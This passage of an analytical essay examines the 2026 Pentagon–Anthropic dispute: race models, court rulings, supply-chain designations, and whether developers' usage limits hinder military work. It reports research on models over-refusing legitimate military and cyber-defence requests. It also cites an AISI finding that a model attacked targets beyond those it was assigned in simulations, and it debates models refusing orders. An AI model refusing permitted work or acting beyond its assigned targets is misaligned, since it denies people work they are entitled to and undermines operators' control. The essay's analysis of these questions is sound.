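| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the performance lost to safety is small enough, even bitter enemies take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by varying how widely capabilities differ between teams. They find less risk where a team gains little by skimping on safety. They do not consider what happens if *k* is zero or negative, so that precautions have no effect on performance or improve it. The formula no longer applies in that case, but every team takes full precautions because taking fewer would not help it win.

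Much of the dispute about governments and AI safety is over the value of *k*. The state demand argument holds only if *k* is well above zero, while the counterargument about reliability puts it near zero or below.

The value surely differs from one precaution to another. Holding a model back for months of testing loses a lot of time in a field that moves this fast, but training an agent to stay within its assigned targets may involve no sacrifice. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A commander who used such an agent against one enemy network might learn afterwards that it had also attacked a company in a neutral country. For that commander, keeping to the target is part of the agent's performance. A ban on mass surveillance does not fit the two-team model,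 because neither team's payoff includes the losses of the people the ban protects.

Direct evidence about *k* is scarce, because researchers who study races tend to decide in advance how much safety precautions hold developers back. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), precautions are an added expense and also slow developers down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race of this sort took their opponent's previous move into account, and that those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This supports the fear that competitive pressure encourages unsafe development, at least among experimental subjects. But because unsafe development was faster in the experiment by design, the result doesn't show whether a defence ministry's own precautions slow it down.

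### Objections to the race framing

In 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that competition in military AI was not an arms race in the strict sense, in which rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. He pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology and that armed forces were spending only a small part of their budgets on it. He still worried that rivals would rush badly tested systems into service. Spending has since grown, so his point about budgets may be out of date.

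It is also unclear whether any one system will settle the race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI will, but so far the lead has kept changing hands. Emil Michael said in September that "every month this industry changes", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael was arguing that the Pentagon should never again depend on a single model, in case its supplier fell behind the frontier. But if leads are that temporary, a state can survive coming second for a few months. The enmity in the model should then be low, and the leader can be more cautious. People who favour racing would answer that some future system will be decisive, and the present pattern doesn't rule that out.

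Other critics accept that governments are racing but think it is a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this case using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In Carlsmith's model, an actor is safe as long as its most capable system stays within its "safety range", the level of capability it knows how to handle. When tests show that the next system will exceed that range, the actor has to hold back. Competition makes holding back harder. It also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so the safety range grows more slowly.

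According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system because falling behind seemed worse. Nobody has yet seen an official knowingly make that choice. Hegseth reasoned similarly when he judged delay more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", though less was at stake.

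These critics dispute that governments gain by acting on the premise, but they do not refute it as a description of what governments want. The model also suggests that talk of a race can make the race more dangerous, because officials can talk each other into enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging projects. In the example above, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety without any technical progress.

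### Whether capability is what states lack

A military can have an excellent model and still get little use from it. An official told Vincent in September 2026 that 20 minutes of work at home with a personal Claude subscription would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's setup of GenAI.mil. Other programs could not call the platform's models, and the official could not build agents on it or give it access to an inbox.

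This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares different systems as well as different models. Access apparently also varies, since a GenAI.mil team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. Even so, a twelvefold difference is larger than most people would expect from switching frontier models.

Courtney found a similar obstacle in the approval process. Before software can run on a military network, it needs an "authority to operate", a formal decision that it is secure enough. Getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied, although Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days. In the Army, approval for the office network does not cover equipment in the field. The services also don't formally recognize each other's test results, so if the Air Force had certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would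 have to repeat the whole process to use it for ships' turbines.

AISI's comparison of open and closed models suggests that if an approval takes six months, downloadable models may have roughly caught up with the approved model by the time military staff can use it. AISI measured only cyber skills, and the gap may be wider in other work. But for a defence ministry's everyday work, quicker approvals and better connections might well help more than a stronger model.

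Cyber operations are the main exception. In the Zero Energy test, each model worked from a single virtual machine with network access. A real operation also needs intelligence about the target, legal approval and a way in, but a small expert team can supply those even if its three million colleagues don't yet have accounts. The premise is therefore strongest for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which have relatively few users and disclose very little of their work.

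If slow adoption is the main problem elsewhere, impatient officials will put pressure on the government's own checks. One way to do this is through Hegseth's monthly board, which can waive requirements. Courtney considers the board too reactive because it deals with obstacles case by case after they arise. He proposes a standing certification process with levels of assurance, so that the services can accept each other's evidence. This would save time by avoiding repeated tests, without skipping tests as a waiver can. Neither remedy involves developers' limits, and the official's complaints about GenAI.mil did not include them.

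## Whether developers' limits hinder government work

The second premise of the state demand argument is that developers' limits hinder legitimate government work. In the Anthropic dispute, the government had every reason to collect examples of this but produced few. According to the undisputed facts in the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, outside the talks over usage limits Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Hegseth told the company's leaders on 24 February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

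### Refusals at the CDC and elsewhere

The best documented refusals are those the CDC received in 2025 from the commercial version of Claude, though the order does not describe the prompts. A plausible explanation is that disease researchers need to ask what makes a germ spread or kill, and a model trained to withhold help with biological weapons may well refuse such questions.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the episode. Judge Rita Lin, in California, treated it as a customer using the wrong product. She cited an Anthropic message that described the problem as "almost resolved", and she found no sign that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or even negligently. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority counted Claude's refusal to answer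 researchers' questions "at one agency", presumably the CDC, among the evidence that made Hegseth's decision reasonable.

Most of this difference comes from the law. Judge Lin applied a statute about adversaries who might sabotage a system, whereas the majority needed only a reasonable fear that the product would fail to do what the department required, whatever the developer's motives. The episode gives each side some evidence about government work. A commercial model's refusals are weak evidence about the version the armed forces used, but they evidently surprised an agency doing its normal work and took some time to fix. Without the number of prompts or the length of the delay, it is hard to tell how serious the disruption was.

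PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on an opinion site, mentions further refusals in the appellate record, involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. It gives no dates or numbers and doesn't say which version of Claude refused. A standard commercial version seems more likely, because Anthropic acknowledged in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the same case, that standard versions may refuse to work with classified material, unlike Claude Gov. If a standard version did refuse, the refusals were a real obstacle for intelligence staff, but one Anthropic had already at least partly addressed with Claude Gov.

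### How often models refuse

Court filings are a poor guide to how often models refuse legitimate requests, because lawyers choose the incidents that suit them. FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) measured refusals directly in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, testing 31 public models and three military ones on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Outright refusals reached 98.2% for the most restrictive model. Some models also deflected up to 21.3% of questions without openly refusing.

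The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, so the company benefits if buyers believe that ordinary models refuse too much. The researchers also showed that refusals can be removed. They asked mostly about subjects where refusals are most likely, such as violence, terrorism and military technology. An officer who uses a model to schedule truck repairs would get far fewer refusals.

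*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell et al., 2026) examines how often models refuse to help people protect computer networks. It uses 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend networks against professional attackers. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. Telling the model that the user had permission increased refusals, perhaps because people who want to misuse a model make the same claim.

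That last result suggests that a soldier can't count on getting an answer by explaining who is asking. Together, the two papers support the premise that developers' limits hinder staff who use ordinary commercial models on sensitive subjects, as the CDC did. They provide much less evidence about Claude Gov, which outside researchers can't test.

### The Maduro operation

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon came to use an exchange about Claude's part in a military operation, apparently this one, as one of its main pieces of evidence that developers' limits hinder its work, although no model refused anything.

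In his memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of their technology during active operations that the contract "clearly permitted". He later explained that he was referring to a remark one unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the military with operational software. According to Bot Mutiny, which quotes the appeals court's opinion, Michael said the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". The connection with Maduro's capture comes from press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role its technology played in the capture.

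Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question, and on 26 February he wrote publicly that it had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the operation or something else. She also noted that Michael had not identified any step Anthropic took to stop the operation.

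Steptoe summarises the evidence more strongly, saying Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. That would be more serious than a question. But Steptoe's summary is hard to reconcile with Michael's own memorandum, in which he complained that Anthropic had questioned something its terms allowed.

By both sides' accounts, the software kept working. The episode matters only because a supplier that asks questions about one operation might object to the next. An officer could reasonably worry about that, but one executive's remark, whose meaning is disputed, is weak evidence that it would happen.

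### Three kinds of cost

The clearest loss occurs when a model refuses a task outright, such as translating an intercepted message about a bombing. The analyst then has to use the next best option, which might be another company's model or a human linguist, and the loss depends on how much worse that option is. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", so the loss is probably modest for most tasks. It would be larger if only one company's model could do the work.

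A refusal causes delay even when the work eventually gets done, because an analyst has to reword the request, try another model or wait for the developer to fix the problem. Ten minutes hardly matters for a report due next week, but it could decide the outcome for a crew trying to identify an incoming missile.

Uncertainty about whether a model will refuse a task adds costs even if it never does. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to sort intercepted messages at night. Two linguists on duty may be enough if the staff are sure the model will work, but they may keep six if they fear it will refuse to sort messages about violence. The headquarters then pays for four extra linguists every night, including nights when the model works.

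Testing reduces this uncertainty but does not eliminate it. If a model answers 3,000 representative test prompts with no refusals, its refusal rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The rule of thumb for this limit is three divided by the number of tests. At a rate of exactly 0.1%, an operation that sends 1,000 independent prompts still has a 63% chance of at least one refusal. Most single refusals would do little harm, but nobody can know beforehand which prompt the model will refuse. The tests also provide little evidence about requests the testers did not anticipate.

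The Pentagon bases its case on this uncertainty. Its lawyers argued at the May hearing that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off service at any time because of its "ideological" views on safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department also warned that people could die if a model refused instructions during an operation.

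The department had good tactical reasons for this choice. It had little evidence that Claude had refused or delayed military tasks, and its own officials had praised the model. An argument about what might happen doesn't require a past incident, and it suits a statute about risk. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess an armed force's predictions about war. At the same hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the vendor were justification enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

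Armed forces plan for equipment failures, and a radio that works 99 times in 100 can still get people killed when it fails. A commander who can't estimate how often equipment will fail has to assume it will fail often.

But the argument also applies to other developers' models. In California, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. A competitor's model may also refuse an unusual request, even if its maker has signed an "any lawful use" clause. Replacing Claude therefore removes the risk that Anthropic will object to a use, but the department would still have to test the next model for unexpected refusals.

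The department's conduct also seems inconsistent with the fear that a refusal would be dangerous in some uses. Hegseth kept Claude available for military use for up to six months after declaring it a risk. He may have had no choice if the military needed it until a replacement was ready. The stronger evidence is that nobody had to work out which uses were the dangerous ones. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth preferred "a clean break" to what it called "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". That inquiry would have been slow, but it would have separated the uses in which a refusal could kill someone from those in which it would only inconvenience an analyst. The department could then have kept Claude out of the dangerous ones.

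### Limits on uses that nobody intends

The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). If so, the limits on those uses would not seem to block or delay any work it plans to do.

Defenders of the Pentagon reply that a commander cannot plan around a supplier's judgement. Both prohibitions are unclear in some cases. A warship under attack by a swarm of drones may need software that fires faster than a person can approve each shot. Such software is autonomous, but whether it is "lethal" may depend on whether anyone is aboard the attacking craft. An intelligence analyst who searches foreign intercepts for American phone numbers may be looking for ten people or ten thousand, and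 the word "mass" doesn't set a threshold. Cautious lawyers will tell their commanders to avoid anything close to the limits, which can discourage uses that Anthropic would have accepted if asked. This is the strongest argument that the limits create what Thayer calls operational uncertainty.

The harm depends on how the supplier can act on its judgement. Anthropic denied in its brief that it had an "operational veto", since it cannot reach a deployed model. During an operation, the department's own lawyers would interpret the contract. Anthropic could act on its own interpretation later, by claiming a breach, declining to renew or training the next model differently. Those are serious problems for a procurement office, though much less serious than software that stops during a battle, and the office could reduce them with tighter definitions and a guaranteed period of supply.

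The department has a better reason to resist the limits than its public statements suggest. An official might want to keep the option of autonomous weapons in case an enemy fields them first, and that option has value even if nobody ever uses it. On that view, the limits do take away something valuable. The department's statement that "We do not intend to" then becomes less reassuring, because it describes present plans that a later Secretary can change. Anthropic wanted a written prohibition because those plans could change.

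### Refusals that protect the state

Some refusals save the user from a mistake, so not every refusal should be counted as a loss. For example, a commander is better off without a model's choice of targets if the model would choose the wrong ones. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed guardrails were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations.

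Software that declined to pass on a target until somebody had checked the no-strike list might have prevented the mistaken American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. A gunship fired on the hospital, which was run by Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. About a minute before firing, the crew had sent the target's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match.

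A sensible military would want that kind of refusal, probably based on its own list and subject to override by a senior officer. A developer's general training would not provide it because the developer doesn't have the list. Kunduz therefore shows why software that can refuse is valuable, but not that the developer should decide when it refuses.

Unlawful orders are harder to leave to the customer's judgment, because the customer gives them. Under American military law, obedience is no defence for a soldier who carries out an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful. Soldiers and clerks who refuse such orders protect the state from its own officials. If a model replaces twenty clerks, twenty fewer people are in a position to object. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, noting that people who seize power illegitimately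 have historically needed many others to cooperate. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

A model is also a poor judge of what is lawful, because it usually receives the prompt without the warrant or intelligence behind it. A soldier can ask a lawyer and has reason to think carefully before refusing an order, since refusing a lawful one may lead to a court-martial.

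A less drastic design would have the model record its objection and ask for a second person's approval before it continues. This would delay legitimate requests somewhat and create a record of illegitimate ones. The protection would depend on who reads the record, and with a system deployed like Claude Gov, everyone able to read it would be on the government's side.

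## How a government can press a developer to drop its limits

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's limits removed, however much or little they hindered its work in practice. The fourth premise of the state demand argument is that governments have the means to get such limits removed. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the US government used or threatened to use five such means against Anthropic.

### Five instruments

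The mildest form of pressure is a contract term. An agency demands a permission, as Hegseth did in January with the "any lawful use" clause, and the developer grants it or loses the contract. The agency is in the strongest position to insist when the developer wants something new. Claude had reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, under a usage policy those companies had agreed to. In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil as well, and the department told the company it would have to remove every restriction.

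An agency can also buy from a rival. It needs no special power for this, since the government may generally choose its suppliers. The pressure this puts on a developer depends on how good the rival's model is and how hard it is to switch. Replacing a model on a classified network requires new security approvals and tests, and staff have to learn how the new model behaves.

A threat to exclude a developer from government work goes further, because the developer has to weigh one disputed clause against all its government business, and perhaps also its business with customers who work for the government. An official gives up almost nothing by making the threat. If it works, the developer signs, nobody sues, and the public may never hear about it. The threats on record are therefore mostly the ones that failed, so such threats may be more effective than the record suggests.

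The government can carry out the threat by designating the developer a supply chain risk, which two federal statutes allow. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from the department's most sensitive information systems, such as those for intelligence work or for commanding troops. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from certain technology purchases and make contractors exclude it from their work for the agency. Under both, the official must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes the 2018 statute as rarely used.

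A government's last option is to compel the developer. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before others. Trump used it in March 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but the prospect of prison would worry its executives.

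It is unclear how the Act would apply to a model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms and that it had never supplied a Claude model without a usage policy. Nobody tested the argument, because the government chose designation instead.

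What compulsion required would also have depended on the limit. The two disputed prohibitions on Claude Gov were promises by the customer, and the model was already running on computers that Anthropic could not access, so an order to supply it without those promises would have required no engineering. An order to retrain the model would have been much more intrusive, because the government would have been telling a private company how its product should answer questions.

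### The ultimatum of February 2026

The record of the talks comes mostly from the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language on these two restrictions between 4 December and 4 March. The exchanges were cordial, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

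The two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in a long essay, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Unnamed sources briefed the press about the talks. In their emails both men complained about the "noise".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and added that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel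 it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Judge Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the designation treated it as a danger. The threats can be consistent, since a product can be indispensable even if its supplier is unreliable. But the department later defended the § 3252 designation by saying that Anthropic might secretly poison its future models. If Hegseth had believed that in February, forcing the company to keep supplying models would have made little sense.

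Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

Trump answered the next day at 3:47 p.m., before Hegseth's deadline had passed. He posted an order on his social media platform telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the US military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers on which it trains and runs its models.

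Civilian agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, "[p]er POTUS". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security followed within days, although the two restrictions had little to do with their work.

The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael signing a four-page memorandum setting out the risk on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signing the designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On Thursday the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

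### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. A company excluded under § 4713 has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The challenge to the § 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February went to Judge Lin.

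On 26 March Judge Lin suspended all the measures before her, including one of the two designations, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Because the second designation remained in force, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude. In September Vincent reported that it was set to move the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

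### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Her free speech test first required the company to show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government then had to show that it *would* have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

The government argued that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Judge Lin did not believe this. Nobody in the department had called the restrictions a supply chain risk during the two years they had been in place. That claim first appears in the record after the dispute became public, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. In his memorandum, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had increased. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public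 example of the company.

The ultimatum fits this account less well. Hegseth tied the penalty to whether Anthropic accepted his clause, and in the version of the meeting that the judge relied on, he did not ask the company to stop criticising him. The government probably had both motives. The judge's finding is most convincing for measures that the contract dispute cannot explain, such as a permanent ban at agencies with no military role or an order covering contractors' unrelated business. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that no statute authorised that order.

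She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She took this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in writing. If stubborn bargaining made a supplier a potential adversary, she reasoned, the statute would place no real limit on the Secretary. In March she had called the government's theory an "Orwellian notion", according to *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*.

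The department had also skipped required steps. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record contains no evidence that anyone had looked for one. Because nobody told Anthropic about the accusations beforehand, the company had no chance to correct the belief that it could switch Claude off during an operation. Judge Lin found that this breached Anthropic's right to due process.

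She granted only part of what Anthropic asked for, rejecting its claim that the President had violated the separation of powers and leaving the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation two to one, in an opinion by Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a partisan but detailed account, explains that Anthropic read the word as covering things like malicious code and compromised foreign technology. Katsas applied it to trained refusals as well, which made manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

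According to the Associated Press, the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also stressed the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed model, so his description fits a model refusing a request better than one shutting down.

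| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors, the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
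| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful |

The statutes explain most of the difference, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. But the statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about motive when the same officials took all these steps within a week. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower measure, which keeps Claude out of the department's own work but does not restrict other agencies. Officials may well have imposed this measure on any supplier that refused the clause. The three judges were already leaning this way in their April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), which named Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

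Henderson agreed to that order but dissented in September. In her view, a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its limits does not pose the sort of danger the statute covers. The quotation comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently an Argentine site's copy of an American news report. A Bloomberg Law passage quoted by PJ Media wrongly names her as the author of the majority opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly says she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the statute, almost certainly because someone dropped a "not".

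Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Lawyers usually read a general word at the end of such a list as covering only acts similar to those before it, which favours Henderson. But Congress had the 2010 statute as a model and replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", so it presumably meant § 4713 to cover more.

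But the majority's reading covers much more. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reasoning every one of them is certain to manipulate its product. The definition then no longer separates risky suppliers from safe ones. A developer's protection is the Secretary's judgement that excluding it is unnecessary, which he can change during a negotiation.

The full court may overturn that reading. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned it to rehear the case, and it had not decided on the petition by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Three cases in eight years are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation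 will stay in force until the judges suspend it or rule against it.

### The argument from democratic authority

Trump and Hegseth defended all these measures by arguing that elected leaders, not companies, decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the future of the armed forces.

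The rhetoric has a serious argument behind it. Force is the most dangerous power a state has. In a democracy, the people who direct it answer to voters, while a supplier's executives answer to its owners. If those executives can attach conditions to equipment that a military operation depends on, they are making defence policy that nobody chose them to make. Their conditions may be humane this time, but the same right would protect any other condition. A supplier with a large business in China could refuse to let its software help defend Taiwan. Something similar happened in 2022, when Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused because he thought the attack risked escalation.

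The argument is stronger for AI than for most supplies. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, whereas a truck maker cannot build a truck that only works in approved places. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with many truck makers. If all the frontier developers adopted the same restriction, the government could not avoid it by switching suppliers, and a few executives would in effect have set a rule for the armed forces.

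A government's authority to decide how force is used doesn't give it a right to any particular company's product. Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government "and decline its business". Other suppliers have declined government business on moral grounds. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer tightened its distribution to keep its products out of executions. Elected legislatures had authorised the death penalty, but states that wanted to carry it out mostly had to look for other drugs and methods. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and remained a government supplier.

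Anthropic did something a little different, because it wanted to sell and keep its conditions. That is harder to defend, since the seller takes the money and still has a say in what the buyer does. But conditions on software are normal, and federal purchasing rules require agencies to buy commercial software under its public licence terms, provided those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the agency's needs. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's conditions for two years and could switch to another supplier. The argument from democratic authority would be much stronger if only one company had a good enough model or if every company insisted on the same limits, but by Hegseth's own account neither was true.

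Congress also has democratic authority, as the President and his Secretary do. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress decided when officials may override a supplier by passing the two designation statutes and the Defense Production Act. The Act is the harshest of the five instruments, but using it would in one respect have had the strongest democratic basis, because Congress wrote it to make unwilling companies serve the national defence, whereas it wrote § 3252 out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code.

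Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. According to Judge Lin's order, Hegseth sent six identical letters, none of which included this information. An official's claim to act for the voters is weaker if he doesn't give their representatives the explanation the law requires.

The courts' role is more contested. In April the D.C. Circuit was reluctant to manage military supply, and judges do lack the knowledge to choose between AI models. But enforcing a statute's limits is a different task, and it protects what an elected legislature decided. Even Thayer agreed with Judge Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. An exchange at Lin's hearing shows why review matters. She asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to cancel a contract solely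 to stop public criticism of the President, and he would not say yes or no. Voters can hold leaders to account for their use of force only if they hear about it, and suppliers are among the few outsiders who know enough to object.

The argument therefore justifies the milder measures fairly well. An elected government may insist on its clause and buy from another company if the first refuses. It can also reasonably keep that company's product out of its own weapons and intelligence systems. But the argument does not support punishing the company through customers whose work is unrelated to the military.

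### How strong the leverage is

Most of the pressure on Anthropic nevertheless came from the threat to its business with those customers. It could have done without its own Pentagon agreement, worth at most $200 million, but it told the California court that it feared the full set of penalties. It expected these to cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by "50–100 percent", and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

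Some of this began at once. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has no part in national defence. Law firms advised military contractors to reconsider their ties with the company. Technology trade associations told the court of cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships among their members, who did not know what to do about products already built with Claude's help.

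How much Anthropic lost is uncertain. According to Military Times, the company says the designation has cost it billions. But the figure in the court record is a forecast of losses under full enforcement, and Judge Lin suspended most of the penalties after four weeks. The government cited reports from April and June of the company's rising revenue as proof that it had suffered no lasting stigma. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, a loss of $5 billion would be about four weeks' revenue.

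Judge Lin gave the growth figures little weight because they date from after her injunction. They cannot show what would have happened without it. But the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout those months, so the figures suggest that exclusion from Pentagon work alone was not enough to cripple a company growing this fast.

The government's demand for capable models also weakened its position. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. According to news reports from around that time, NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use the model. A government that wants the strongest AI cannot easily exclude a company that makes it, so the first premise of the state demand argument limits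 the fourth.

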